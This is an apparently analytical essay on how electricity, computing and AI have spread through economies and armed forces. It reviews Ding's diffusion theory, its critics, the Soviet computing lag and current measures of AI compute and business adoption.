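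The first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to replace steam engines and left the shafts and belts in place. This saved some fuel, but the factories worked much as before.

Under group drive, the next arrangement, several motors each turned a shorter shaft that served one group of machines. Managers could shut down one group while the others kept running. Factories still had overhead belts, and managers still had to arrange machines around a shaft.

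Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and used power only while it was working. With the shafts gone, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move heavy parts through space that belts had once filled. Most of the productivity gain came from redesigning the factory in this way, so owners who only replaced an engine with a motor missed most of it.

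Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), on which David drew, traces how the power supply of American factories changed. The approximate figures are:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5 per cent |
| 1909 | A quarter |
| 1919 | Just over half |
| 1929 | Four-fifths |

Electric motors thus passed the halfway mark nearly forty years after the first public power stations opened in 1882. David gives several reasons for the delay. Owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked, so electricity spread fastest in industries that were building new ones. Power from utilities was expensive at first. Few architects and engineers knew how to design a factory for unit drive, a shortage of the kind Ding considers decisive.

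Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration. His estimate doesn't prove that motors caused it, because other methods of mass production were spreading in the same years and often in the same factories.

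### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity had been growing by roughly 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, about half the rate of the decades before. In the mid-1990s growth rose to nearly 3 per cent, with the largest gains in industries that made computers or used them heavily. The faster growth faded after about 2004. An extra 1.3 percentage points a year for nine years adds about 12 per cent to output per hour, a large gain for an economy, though small compared with the growth some people envision from AI.

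Part of Solow's paradox comes from how statisticians measure output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, new ways of working and reorganised data. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost, but mostly do not count what it creates as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high once the investments start to raise output. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

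Suppose an economy uses inputs worth 100 to produce goods worth 100. For five years it moves 5 units of its inputs each year from making goods to redesigning its firms. Statisticians count only the 95 units of goods, so they report that productivity has fallen by 5 per cent. After five years, the economy has built up 25 units of know-how and new routines. If these return 12 per cent a year once the redesign is finished, the economy then produces 103 units of goods, and statisticians report a rise of more than 8 per cent from 95. If they had counted the redesign as output and the know-how as an input, they would have found no change in productivity in either period. In a real economy, the technology would usually raise true productivity as well, and the mismeasurement would distort the timing of the gain.

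Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected the American figures for hidden investments connected with computers and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official statistics. That correction is larger than the 12 per cent gain from the boom.

A planner comparing two rivals could easily misread figures like these. If one state moves 5 per cent of its inputs into reorganisation and another moves 1 per cent, the first will seem less productive for years, even though it is preparing better for the technology. But the J-curve can also become an excuse for disappointing productivity, because anyone can claim that the gains are still to come. A government that relies on this explanation needs separate evidence that firms are retraining staff and changing how they work. If firms are only buying software licences, they are making little of the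 hidden investment that would raise productivity later.

### How well Ding's theory holds up

Ding claims less than some of his readers think. He told a podcast run by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. He asks how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. Diffusion could be the right answer to that question and still account for only a small part of the change in power, compared with population, resources, empire and war.

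Three main cases are also few. If each case had only two possible outcomes, a theory with no merit would match all three by luck one time in eight. Ding checks more than outcomes, including the timing and breadth of growth in each case, but he has some freedom in choosing which technology to follow. In the first industrial revolution it could be the steam engine, iron machinery or the factory system, and in the second it could be machine tools, electricity or the combustion engine. A historian who knows which country won may unconsciously pick the technology that country used best. Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers in *Asia Policy*, makes the related objection that the theory is of little use to a government that can't tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose.

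Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess before a technology's full effects appear, for instance by counting how many fields have patents that mention it. This answer is fairly convincing for AI, which firms already use in many industries. It is weaker for choosing between AI and other candidates such as green energy, which could need different skills and institutions.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify which arrangements make a country's skill infrastructure good, and tends to infer its quality from the fact that diffusion happened. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the arrangements precisely, but argues that institutions as different as night lectures for mechanics and computer science degrees have served the same function. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if any institution that widens the relevant skills counts as good skill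 infrastructure, the theory is hard to refute and a government still doesn't know which institutions to build. The statistical test is less open to this objection because it uses a measure of universities that doesn't depend on whether computers spread.

The same test does not show which way causation runs. Countries with many computers need more software engineers, so universities may expand to meet the demand. A rich country can also afford both more computers and more university places. Wei and Solingen ask whether great powers spread technology because they already have geopolitical ambitions, and whether war often comes first. They also raise the possibility that an early monopoly helps a country spread a technology at home, which would make leading-sector theory partly right. Japan is evidence against this, since its dominance in electronics did not lead to wide use of computers. Ding's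 reply does not discuss the wider question of causation in any detail, and three historical cases are too few to settle it.

David Kang has a simpler explanation of Japan's failure: Japan was too small. He puts its population at about a third of America's, though Ding's figure of about half is closer. Even at half, Japan would have needed to produce twice as much per person as America to match the size of its economy. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that by this measure Japan's challenge was serious. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent.

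Kang is probably right that Japan was never likely to have the larger economy. Ding's theory is more useful for explaining why output per head stopped converging at 85 per cent. The collapse of Japan's property and share prices in the early 1990s, and the banking crisis that followed, must explain some of that too. Kang blames complacency and a failure to reform. His explanation overlaps with Ding's, because a country that avoids economic reform also tends to be slow to reorganise its offices around computers.

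Kang argues that China today could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per head, because it has four times as many people. Ding rejects this reasoning because a large population also consumes resources that a state might otherwise use to project power. He puts China's economy at 65 per cent of America's, so Chinese output per head is about 16 per cent of the American figure. Multiplying total output by output per head is one way to combine size and efficiency. On that measure, Japan at its peak scores about 60 per cent of the American level and China about 10 per cent. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, however, China's total output is already larger than America's. A planner therefore has to decide what kind of power matters before asking whether diffusion will shift it.

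Drezner's other complaints concern politics. If Ding is right, shifts in power begin decades before anyone sees them, and planning for them is "beyond the political incentives of even the most far-sighted policymakers". Drezner also finds little in the book about the people who lose from new technology and may resist it. Ding accepts that politics needs more study. He notes that wide diffusion benefits many scattered people, while support for a single industry benefits a few, who lobby for it. He suspects that decentralised education systems adjust better to new demands for skills. He thinks his work can at least warn policymakers against measures that damage diffusion, such as turning away foreign students who would have become engineers, but says the rest is their job.

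### Using the precedents as base rates

A base rate is how often or how quickly something happened in similar past cases. Before studying AI itself, a planner can start with how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to raise productivity substantially.

| Technology | Early landmark | When large gains appeared | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Mid to late nineteenth century | Up to 100 years |
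| Electricity | Public power stations, 1882 | 1920s | 40 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | 25 years |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

These delays depend heavily on the starting date we choose. If we count from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, computing took about 45 years, as long as electricity did. For AI, a delay of 25 to 40 years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the large gains between 2047 and 2062. Counting from 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, would put them between 2037 and 2052.

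The delays in the table also get shorter, which fits Comin and Hobijn's finding that countries adopt newer technologies faster. If the delay shrank from computing to AI by the same proportion as it did from electricity to computing, it would last about 15 years, and AI's large gains would appear around 2037 even counting from the later start date. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to treat 40 years as the slow end of the range and to take seriously the possibility of large gains in the 2030s.

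Computing provides a base rate for the size of the gain. It added roughly 12 per cent to American output per hour during its best nine years. A rival that missed the whole boom would have fallen behind by that much, though most rivals would have shared some of the gain. A gap of that size matters for long-term competition, but a planner who expects AI to produce a much larger one is assuming that AI will raise productivity more than computing did and should explain why.

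Changes of leader are the hardest to estimate. The leading economy changed in two of Ding's three main cases, but this doesn't mean AI has a two-in-three chance of producing a new leader. Historians pay most attention to technologies that came with great changes, so the sample leaves out those that spread everywhere without changing any ranking. It is safer to infer that diffusion can produce a new leader, but that the incumbent can also keep its place, as the United States did against Japan.

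### What could make AI faster or slower

Electricity spread slowly partly because power stations and cables had to be built first. AI needs no new wiring in most offices, because it runs over the internet connections, phones and computers that firms already have. It does need data centres and more electricity, but a few companies can provide these for millions of customers.

A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and find someone to install them, whereas an AI company can release a new model everywhere at once. But access was only part of the delay in benefiting from electricity, because some owners replaced their steam engines with motors and kept the old shafts. The modern equivalent may be a firm that gives every employee a chatbot but leaves its procedures, job descriptions and approval chains unchanged.

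AI could also help with the reorganisation, which electric motors could not do. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because its self-replication could drive its diffusion. If AI can do the work of the software engineers a country lacks, Ding's skills mechanism would matter much less, and countries with weak technical education could catch up more quickly. Someone would still have to decide how to reorganise the firm and take responsibility when it fails, so management and law might become the scarcer resources. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's findings suggest that good management is already scarce.

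Other factors could lengthen the delay. An electric motor does the same thing every time, but an AI system can make a mistake that looks like good work, so firms have to pay people to check its work or redesign tasks so that errors do little harm. Models also change every few months, and a manager who expects a much better one next year may put off an expensive redesign to avoid doing it twice. Workers and professions who stand to lose can press for rules that slow adoption, and Wei and Solingen cite the American government's efforts to block renewable energy as an example of politics stopping a promising technology. They also raise the problem of dependence on foreign platforms. A state that builds its civil service around another state's models could have to start again if it lost access.

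A shorter delay would not necessarily make AI more decisive. In the two-lag model, halving both countries' deployment lags halved the follower's advantage in deployment, from twelve months to six. A shorter lead is worth less unless AI is also improving faster. Features that speed up adoption everywhere, such as instant distribution, therefore tend to narrow the differences between states, while advantages that only some countries have, such as good management, cheap electricity and secure access to models, can widen them.

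## What electricity and computing show about military power

A factory that misuses electric motors loses business to competitors, but an army can misuse a technology for decades without finding out, because it seldom fights. So the economic history of electricity offers only a first guess at how AI might change armed forces.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that a general-purpose technology improves an army in many small ways over decades. Part of the gain comes from civilian factories becoming able to produce more weapons. They also argue that the technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

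### How electricity reached the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe study the electrification of war from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War, using engineers' trade journals, officers' writings and wartime records. They compare Britain, which electrified its forces early, with Russia, a great power that did not. To check whether Russia was slow to adopt new military technology in general, they also compare the two countries' submarines, which appeared in the same years and changed naval war but had few civilian uses.

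Around 1900, many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. One writer predicted in 1896 that electric rays of destruction would revolutionise warfare, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. In 1911 an American magazine imagined invisible currents blowing up ammunition stores in the battles of 1950. Nobody built the death rays, but electricity lit harbours with searchlights, fired guns and, above all, carried messages. Electrical range-finders and communications also helped make possible the dreadnought, the new battleship of the 1900s, by letting its crew aim its heavy guns together at long range.

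Ding and Dafoe think the current interest in killer robots repeats the mistake. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in weapons.

Electricity also helped armies indirectly, because factories with a motor on each machine could mass-produce standard weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity explains only part of that output, because the United States also had a much larger economy and its factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. This kind of advantage also matters only if a war lasts long enough for factory output to affect it.

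Even the leading armed forces did not use the main electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War, more than four decades after the first practical dynamos. Late adopters took until the interwar years or later. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board ship. Radio let admirals give orders to captains who had previously acted on their own once out of sight of land.

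Submarines, by contrast, went from the first modern boat in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies by 1913. Ding and Dafoe treat these 13 years as a short delay, but radio took only 15, so a single electrical device spread about as slowly as a single new weapon. The long delay applies to electrical uses as a whole, including some, such as radar, that nobody had yet invented. Similarly, a defence ministry could be using a few AI tools regularly within years and still wait decades for most of the benefit.

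### Why Britain's forces electrified and Russia's did not

Armed forces depended on civilian industry for electricity because most of the money and work were there. In the years before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilians of similar ability could make about $100. The army also had to follow industry on equipment. It had built its coastal forts to run on direct current while power companies were moving to alternating current, and it eventually switched because of the cost of maintaining a separate system.

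Britain had a far larger electricity industry than Russia, whose output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also looked at more than eight thousand men in the English county of Middlesex who appealed against conscription. Among those who said their civilian work served the country better, a much larger share worked in electrical trades than in chemicals, steel or submarines. This evidence is weaker than the output figures because it comes from one county and concerns men trying to stay out of the army.

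The Russian military tried to electrify by training scientists, subsidising domestic firms and testing their equipment. It did well in a few areas. Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn from Russian experts on electric mines, and in 1904 the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and bought essential parts such as high-voltage transformers abroad. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian factories could not make these parts.

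Poor communications hurt Russia badly at the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders and went on to capture roughly 100,000 men. Two writers whom Ding and Dafoe quote, a former US Army signals chief and a military historian, blame the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication". That is probably too strong, since other Russian armies, no better equipped, defeated Austria-Hungary in Galicia in the following weeks.

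Russia came closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's Bars class sank eight. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness cannot explain Russia's failure with electricity. But diesel-electric submarines run on batteries and electric motors under water, so Russia's success with them was partly a success with electricity. Many of the Bars boats also went to sea with weaker engines than planned, because the war had stopped deliveries from Germany. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a state with weak industry can master a few uses of a technology but will struggle to spread it through its armed forces.

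Germany would have been a harder test of the theory because its electrical industry, home to Siemens and AEG, was stronger than Britain's. Yet Ding and Dafoe's best example of electricity's effect on the war is Britain's breaking of German diplomatic codes, which exposed the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico. British ships had cut Germany's undersea cables at the start of the war, which pushed German messages onto routes that Britain could tap. Britain's naval codebreakers also had a codebook that the Russians had recovered from a wrecked German cruiser. A strong electrical industry may be necessary for electrifying an army, but it did not decide the contest between Britain and Germany, since both had one.

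### Whether such technologies narrow the gaps between armies

Other political scientists expect general-purpose technologies to make armies more equal. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains how AI could do this. Companies develop AI for profit, so foreign companies have a reason to copy it quickly. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less, and researchers often publish their methods. If military AI closely resembles commercial AI, a state that gets ahead will not stay ahead for long.

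His historical example is the railway. Prussia was the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph to move armies quickly, but it had invented none of them, and every country in Europe had access to them at about the same time. Merchants who wanted faster freight paid for dense rail networks in many countries, so no army could keep a lead in railways.

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, also emphasises who drives an innovation. He thinks general-purpose technologies have a greater levelling effect than prestige technologies such as space programmes, which cost more to start and rely more on governments.

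Horowitz also takes the opposite possibility seriously. Computing could be too expensive for all but the richest countries, and the most valuable military systems might have no civilian equivalent. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has few commercial uses, and the military version of even an ordinary image-recognition system has to withstand jamming and hacking. The leading armed forces would then widen their lead over everyone else, although they could still overtake one another.

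Some of this disagreement is about what counts as having a technology. For Ding and Dafoe, an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified, while Horowitz's argument about copying is mostly about how quickly others can acquire the technology. Drezner compares general-purpose technologies only with prestige projects, so they could narrow the gap between states more than a Moon landing does and still favour industrial states.

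The claim in *Engines of power* is also conditional. A general-purpose technology preserves the existing military order only if the strongest armed forces also have the best links to industry. If a challenger has better links, the order may change. The theory predicts that the United States and China, which both have large AI industries, will gain relative to states without one, but it does not predict a winner between them.

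### Cost and organisational change

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, had earlier proposed a more general account of who adopts a military innovation, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. A state needs enough money to buy or build the technology. It also needs what he calls organisational capital, the ability to change how its forces recruit, train and fight. Several of his cases appear in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book:

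| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies; others turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles or relied on an ally |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | Mainly major powers; many capable states relied on American protection |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA |

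Being ahead can make the organisational change harder. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The dreadnought gave Germany a similar opening, because it had no large, outdated fleet to abandon, and it gained on Britain.

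AI would need several rows in this table. Software that sorts drone footage is fairly easy to adopt because pilots and commanders keep their jobs. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones is much harder because fighter pilots run most air forces. Horowitz therefore expects the uses that need the largest changes to shift relative power the most, since some leading armed forces will fail to make them.

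The theory's weak point is measuring organisational capital before the outcome is known. Horowitz treats an organisation's high research spending, young age and broad idea of its task as signs of it. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, object to his use of age to measure it in terrorist groups and propose size instead. Inferring an army's flexibility from its adoption of an innovation does not explain why it adopted the innovation, and some accounts of national skill infrastructure have the same problem.

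Together, the two theories explain more than either does alone. The US Navy took 15 years to accept radio even though the country had one of the world's strongest electrical industries, and Britain had all the industry it needed to lead in carriers. Russia had officers who were eager to electrify but no industry to supply them. Today's American forces seem closer to the Navy's position than to Russia's, because American AI companies are strong but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks to the forces' use of AI.

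### The Soviet Union and the computer

The Soviet Union lagged in computing but understood its military importance very well. From the mid-1970s, Soviet officers argued that linking sensors, computers and guided weapons would let an army find and destroy targets deep behind the front. They called this a military-technical revolution and thought that precise conventional strikes could approach the effect of small nuclear weapons. The idea's best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalls in a foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002) that the United States was building the technology while Soviet theorists worked out what it meant. His office recommended investing more in such systems partly because these systems worried the Soviets.

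Adamsky judges in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that the Soviets had the better ideas but never put them into practice. They had assumed that both sides would equip their forces with the new weapons at the same rate, so the side with the better concept would win, but the Soviet computer industry could not keep pace.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and over ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA's analysts suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. For the gap, they blamed central planning that could not adapt to design changes, secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and managers who had little reason to take risks. Some Soviet officials also feared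 that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

Buying foreign equipment did not solve the problem. The Soviets bought a complete factory from Japan to make a type of computer memory, and took it over in December 1976. It could produce 120 million bits a year, but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. The equipment worked, but the Soviet metals used in production were of poor quality.

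The CIA found it hard to tell how much the lag in computing hurt Soviet weapons. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers each because a single computer was unreliable, while American Minuteman missiles carried one, but no Soviet test failure could be traced to the computers. High-priority projects generally got enough computers. Its analysts expected the most serious harm in missile defence and real-time command, which need to process large amounts of data quickly. Precision warfare on the scale Ogarkov imagined also needed this.

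### What Western export controls contributed

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan also restricted what their firms could sell to the Soviet bloc, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its list covered more than 500 items. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how restricted technology still reached the bloc. Britain used exceptions to sell computers. In 1974 the Nixon administration made it easier to export more powerful machines, provided Western inspectors could check in the Soviet Union how buyers used them. Soviet agents also stole designs. A report distributed by the Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that the Warsaw Pact often made new weapons with direct help from Western technology. The Reagan administration then tightened the controls.

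According to Leese, Soviet planners called in 1970 for a 260 per cent increase in computer production, which their industry could not achieve. The Soviet Union copied IBM designs, bought Western machines and cut back its own development, which left it more vulnerable when the West stopped selling to it.

It is hard to say how much CoCom contributed to the lag. The causes the CIA lists are nearly all domestic, and its analysts expected the gap to widen even though the Soviets were still acquiring Western hardware and software. They also thought that a complete production plant or detailed know-how from abroad could close a particular gap for a while. The controls probably mattered, but less than the Soviet economy's own failings. Their effect on the Soviets would be a poor guide to what similar controls can do to a country that is good at manufacturing.

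### What the Soviet case can and cannot show

In 1982 the United States demonstrated the main parts of Assault Breaker, a programme that combined airborne radar, computers and missiles carrying many small guided munitions. The Soviets had simulated a war against it in 1979 and concluded that their plan for Europe would fail if Assault Breaker worked as advertised. By the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had fielded precision weapons, stealth aircraft and airborne radar. According to a Department of Defense report, Russian experts regarded that war as the first appearance of the new way of fighting. The change was far from complete, since guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs American aircraft dropped. In 1992 Krepinevich still expected the full transition to take several decades.

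This case adds to the evidence from electricity because Soviet leaders foresaw the change, wanted it and spent heavily on their armed forces, yet could not get enough of the computers they needed. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear missiles, so general poverty or military incompetence is a less convincing explanation. The missile comparison serves the same purpose as the submarine in the electricity case, but it is weaker evidence because the Soviets reached parity by spending 10 to 15 per cent of their national product on the military.

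The case cannot show that computing would have won a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, because Iraq's badly led army was a poor substitute for the Soviet one. The most quoted testimony is also open to doubt. In 1983 Ogarkov told Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former official, that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, which might require a political one. Gelb published the conversation nine years later, and Ogarkov had a reason to describe the gap as dire, since he was pressing his government for more money when they spoke.

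The American lead lasted for decades, then shrank quickly as other states caught up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that essentially any country, and even an armed group such as Yemen's Houthis, can now carry out precision strikes of some kind. The US Navy has fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost perhaps $20,000. This history suggests that both sides of the levelling dispute can be right about the same technology, because industrial capacity determines who gains first, and cheap commercial parts later spread the simpler uses to almost everyone.

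### Questions for a planner

These cases suggest questions a planner can ask about a country's armed forces before a war. Can they hire or borrow engineers from the AI industry, even though they will rarely match its pay? Do they accept commercial products and standards, as the US Army finally did with alternating current, or pay more each year to keep their own? Which officers would lose authority if a new system worked well? If foreign suppliers cut off chips, as they did to Russia in the middle of a war, or AI models, how much would still run, and could domestic firms replace the rest?

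A planner should also ask how widely a rival uses AI. Russian mines and Soviet missile computers worked, but an observer who looked only at them would have overestimated the Russian and Soviet militaries as a whole. Routine use in supply, maintenance and staff work is a better sign that an army can keep absorbing new applications.

The historical evidence for this is thin. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they have only one case, and the Soviet case lacks an equally careful comparison. They estimate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its military effects might not mature until around the 2050s. Many other writers at the time expected this to take ten to twenty years.

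AI also differs from electricity in its autonomy, which Ding and Dafoe mention as a reason for caution. If AI can do the work of scarce engineers in an army, as it might in firms, the army's links to a strong civilian workforce would matter less. AI is easier to copy, too. The CIA estimated in 1985 that Soviet engineers would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, while a novice could duplicate a stolen program at once. A stolen AI model is more like the program, although the thief still needs the chips to run it.

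Autonomy shortens delays less when a military must buy vehicles, retrain brigades or persuade admirals to give up their ships. A planner might therefore use electricity's adoption timeline as a rough guide for land and sea forces, but not for cyber units, which already deploy new technology quickly.

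## How to measure which economies are putting AI to use

To raise its output with AI, a country first needs inputs: computing power, electricity and skilled people. Its firms and workers then have to adopt AI tools and use them for a meaningful share of their work before an hour of work can produce more. Economists call that share the intensity of use. A planner can measure a rival at any of these stages. Inputs are the easiest to compare between countries, but they are the least direct measure of economic power.

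### Compute, electricity and skills

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on what they count, and smuggling may explain part of the difference between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (the usual unit for comparing AI chips) into China by then, about a third of the country's total compute, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

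China's official total is lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 exaflops for June 2025, from a Chinese conference on computing power. An H100 provides roughly a thousandth of an exaflop, so this is about 800,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about two million in December 2025. The official count is unlikely to include smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how analysts estimate the size of a data centre they cannot visit. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. The analysts check satellite images for signs that a building is running, such as the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave above the cooling towers. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, and the number of chips from that power, company statements and what Huawei can supply. They estimate that the site has 170 megawatts of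 power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips, which is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts in September, so Horinger has 18 per cent of its power but only 7 per cent of its compute. Electricity is therefore a poor measure of compute. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But it cannot turn this into an equal amount of AI as long as its chips do less than half as much computing per watt and Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia.

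Compute is also a poor measure of who is using AI, because a data centre can serve customers anywhere. If a Danish insurer runs a model on a server in Virginia, the compute is counted in the United States even though the use is in Denmark. The number of data centres is an even worse measure, because it gives Colossus 2 the same weight as a small server hall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

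Skills are the hardest input to compare. Ding counted the universities that employ at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. But his theory of skill infrastructure is about ordinary engineers, and a university can train many of them without publishing at top conferences. China's education ministry has approved AI degrees at more than 500 universities since 2019, which suggests that China is ahead, although approval does not guarantee that the degrees are good.

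### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey ending on 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent had, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. Firms seem to be adopting AI faster than they planned. Between December and May, only 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months (US Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

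Changes in the question make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, and then about AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes in September 2025 and about 30 per cent in February 2026. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have more than doubled in five months. Under the new wording alone, adoption still rose fast, from about 30 per cent in February to 40.7 per cent by October.

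The bureau changed the question again on 19 October because of an executive order by President Trump, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported in December that the share of uncertain answers had risen. The early October survey is therefore the safest one to use for now.

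Other American figures are much higher. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from late 2025, in which about 18 per cent of firms, 41 per cent of workers and 78 per cent of businesses were using AI. The 78 per cent comes from the Atlanta Fed, which surveys senior leaders. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, points out that this survey weights firms by headcount, so if one executive at a large bank reports using AI somewhere in the bank, all its employees count towards the figure. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the Census survey, weighting by employment raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent.

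*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives two more figures, one from Ramp, a business payments company that sees which of its customers pay for AI, and one from McKinsey, a consultancy that surveys managers around the world.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
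| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US businesses whose leaders report AI use, weighted by headcount | 78% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Managers worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

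McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from big companies, and 36 per cent work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's customers are not typical either, but *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, presents Ramp's result as the share "of all businesses". The Census figure is the best of these for comparing economies because its sample represents the whole country.

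Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees. According to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's latest report, 20 per cent of them used AI in 2025, up from 8.1 per cent in 2023. The share varied widely, from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Among American firms with 10 to 49 employees, which make up most of those above Eurostat's threshold, 22 to 24 per cent used AI in October 2026. Since the EU's share rose by more than six points between 2024 and 2025, the EU as a whole may not be behind the United States.

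Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI, partly from anonymous data on more than a billion Windows devices. *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome, gives the results for the second quarter of 2026. The world average was 18.8 per cent. The United States ranked 21st with 33 per cent, behind Singapore (64.3) and South Korea (40.6) but ahead of Japan (24.7).

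These estimates are least reliable for China, the country American strategists care about most. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the data have limited coverage in parts of China and leave out AI features inside other software. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's earlier figures of 15.4 per cent for China and 26.3 per cent for the United States.

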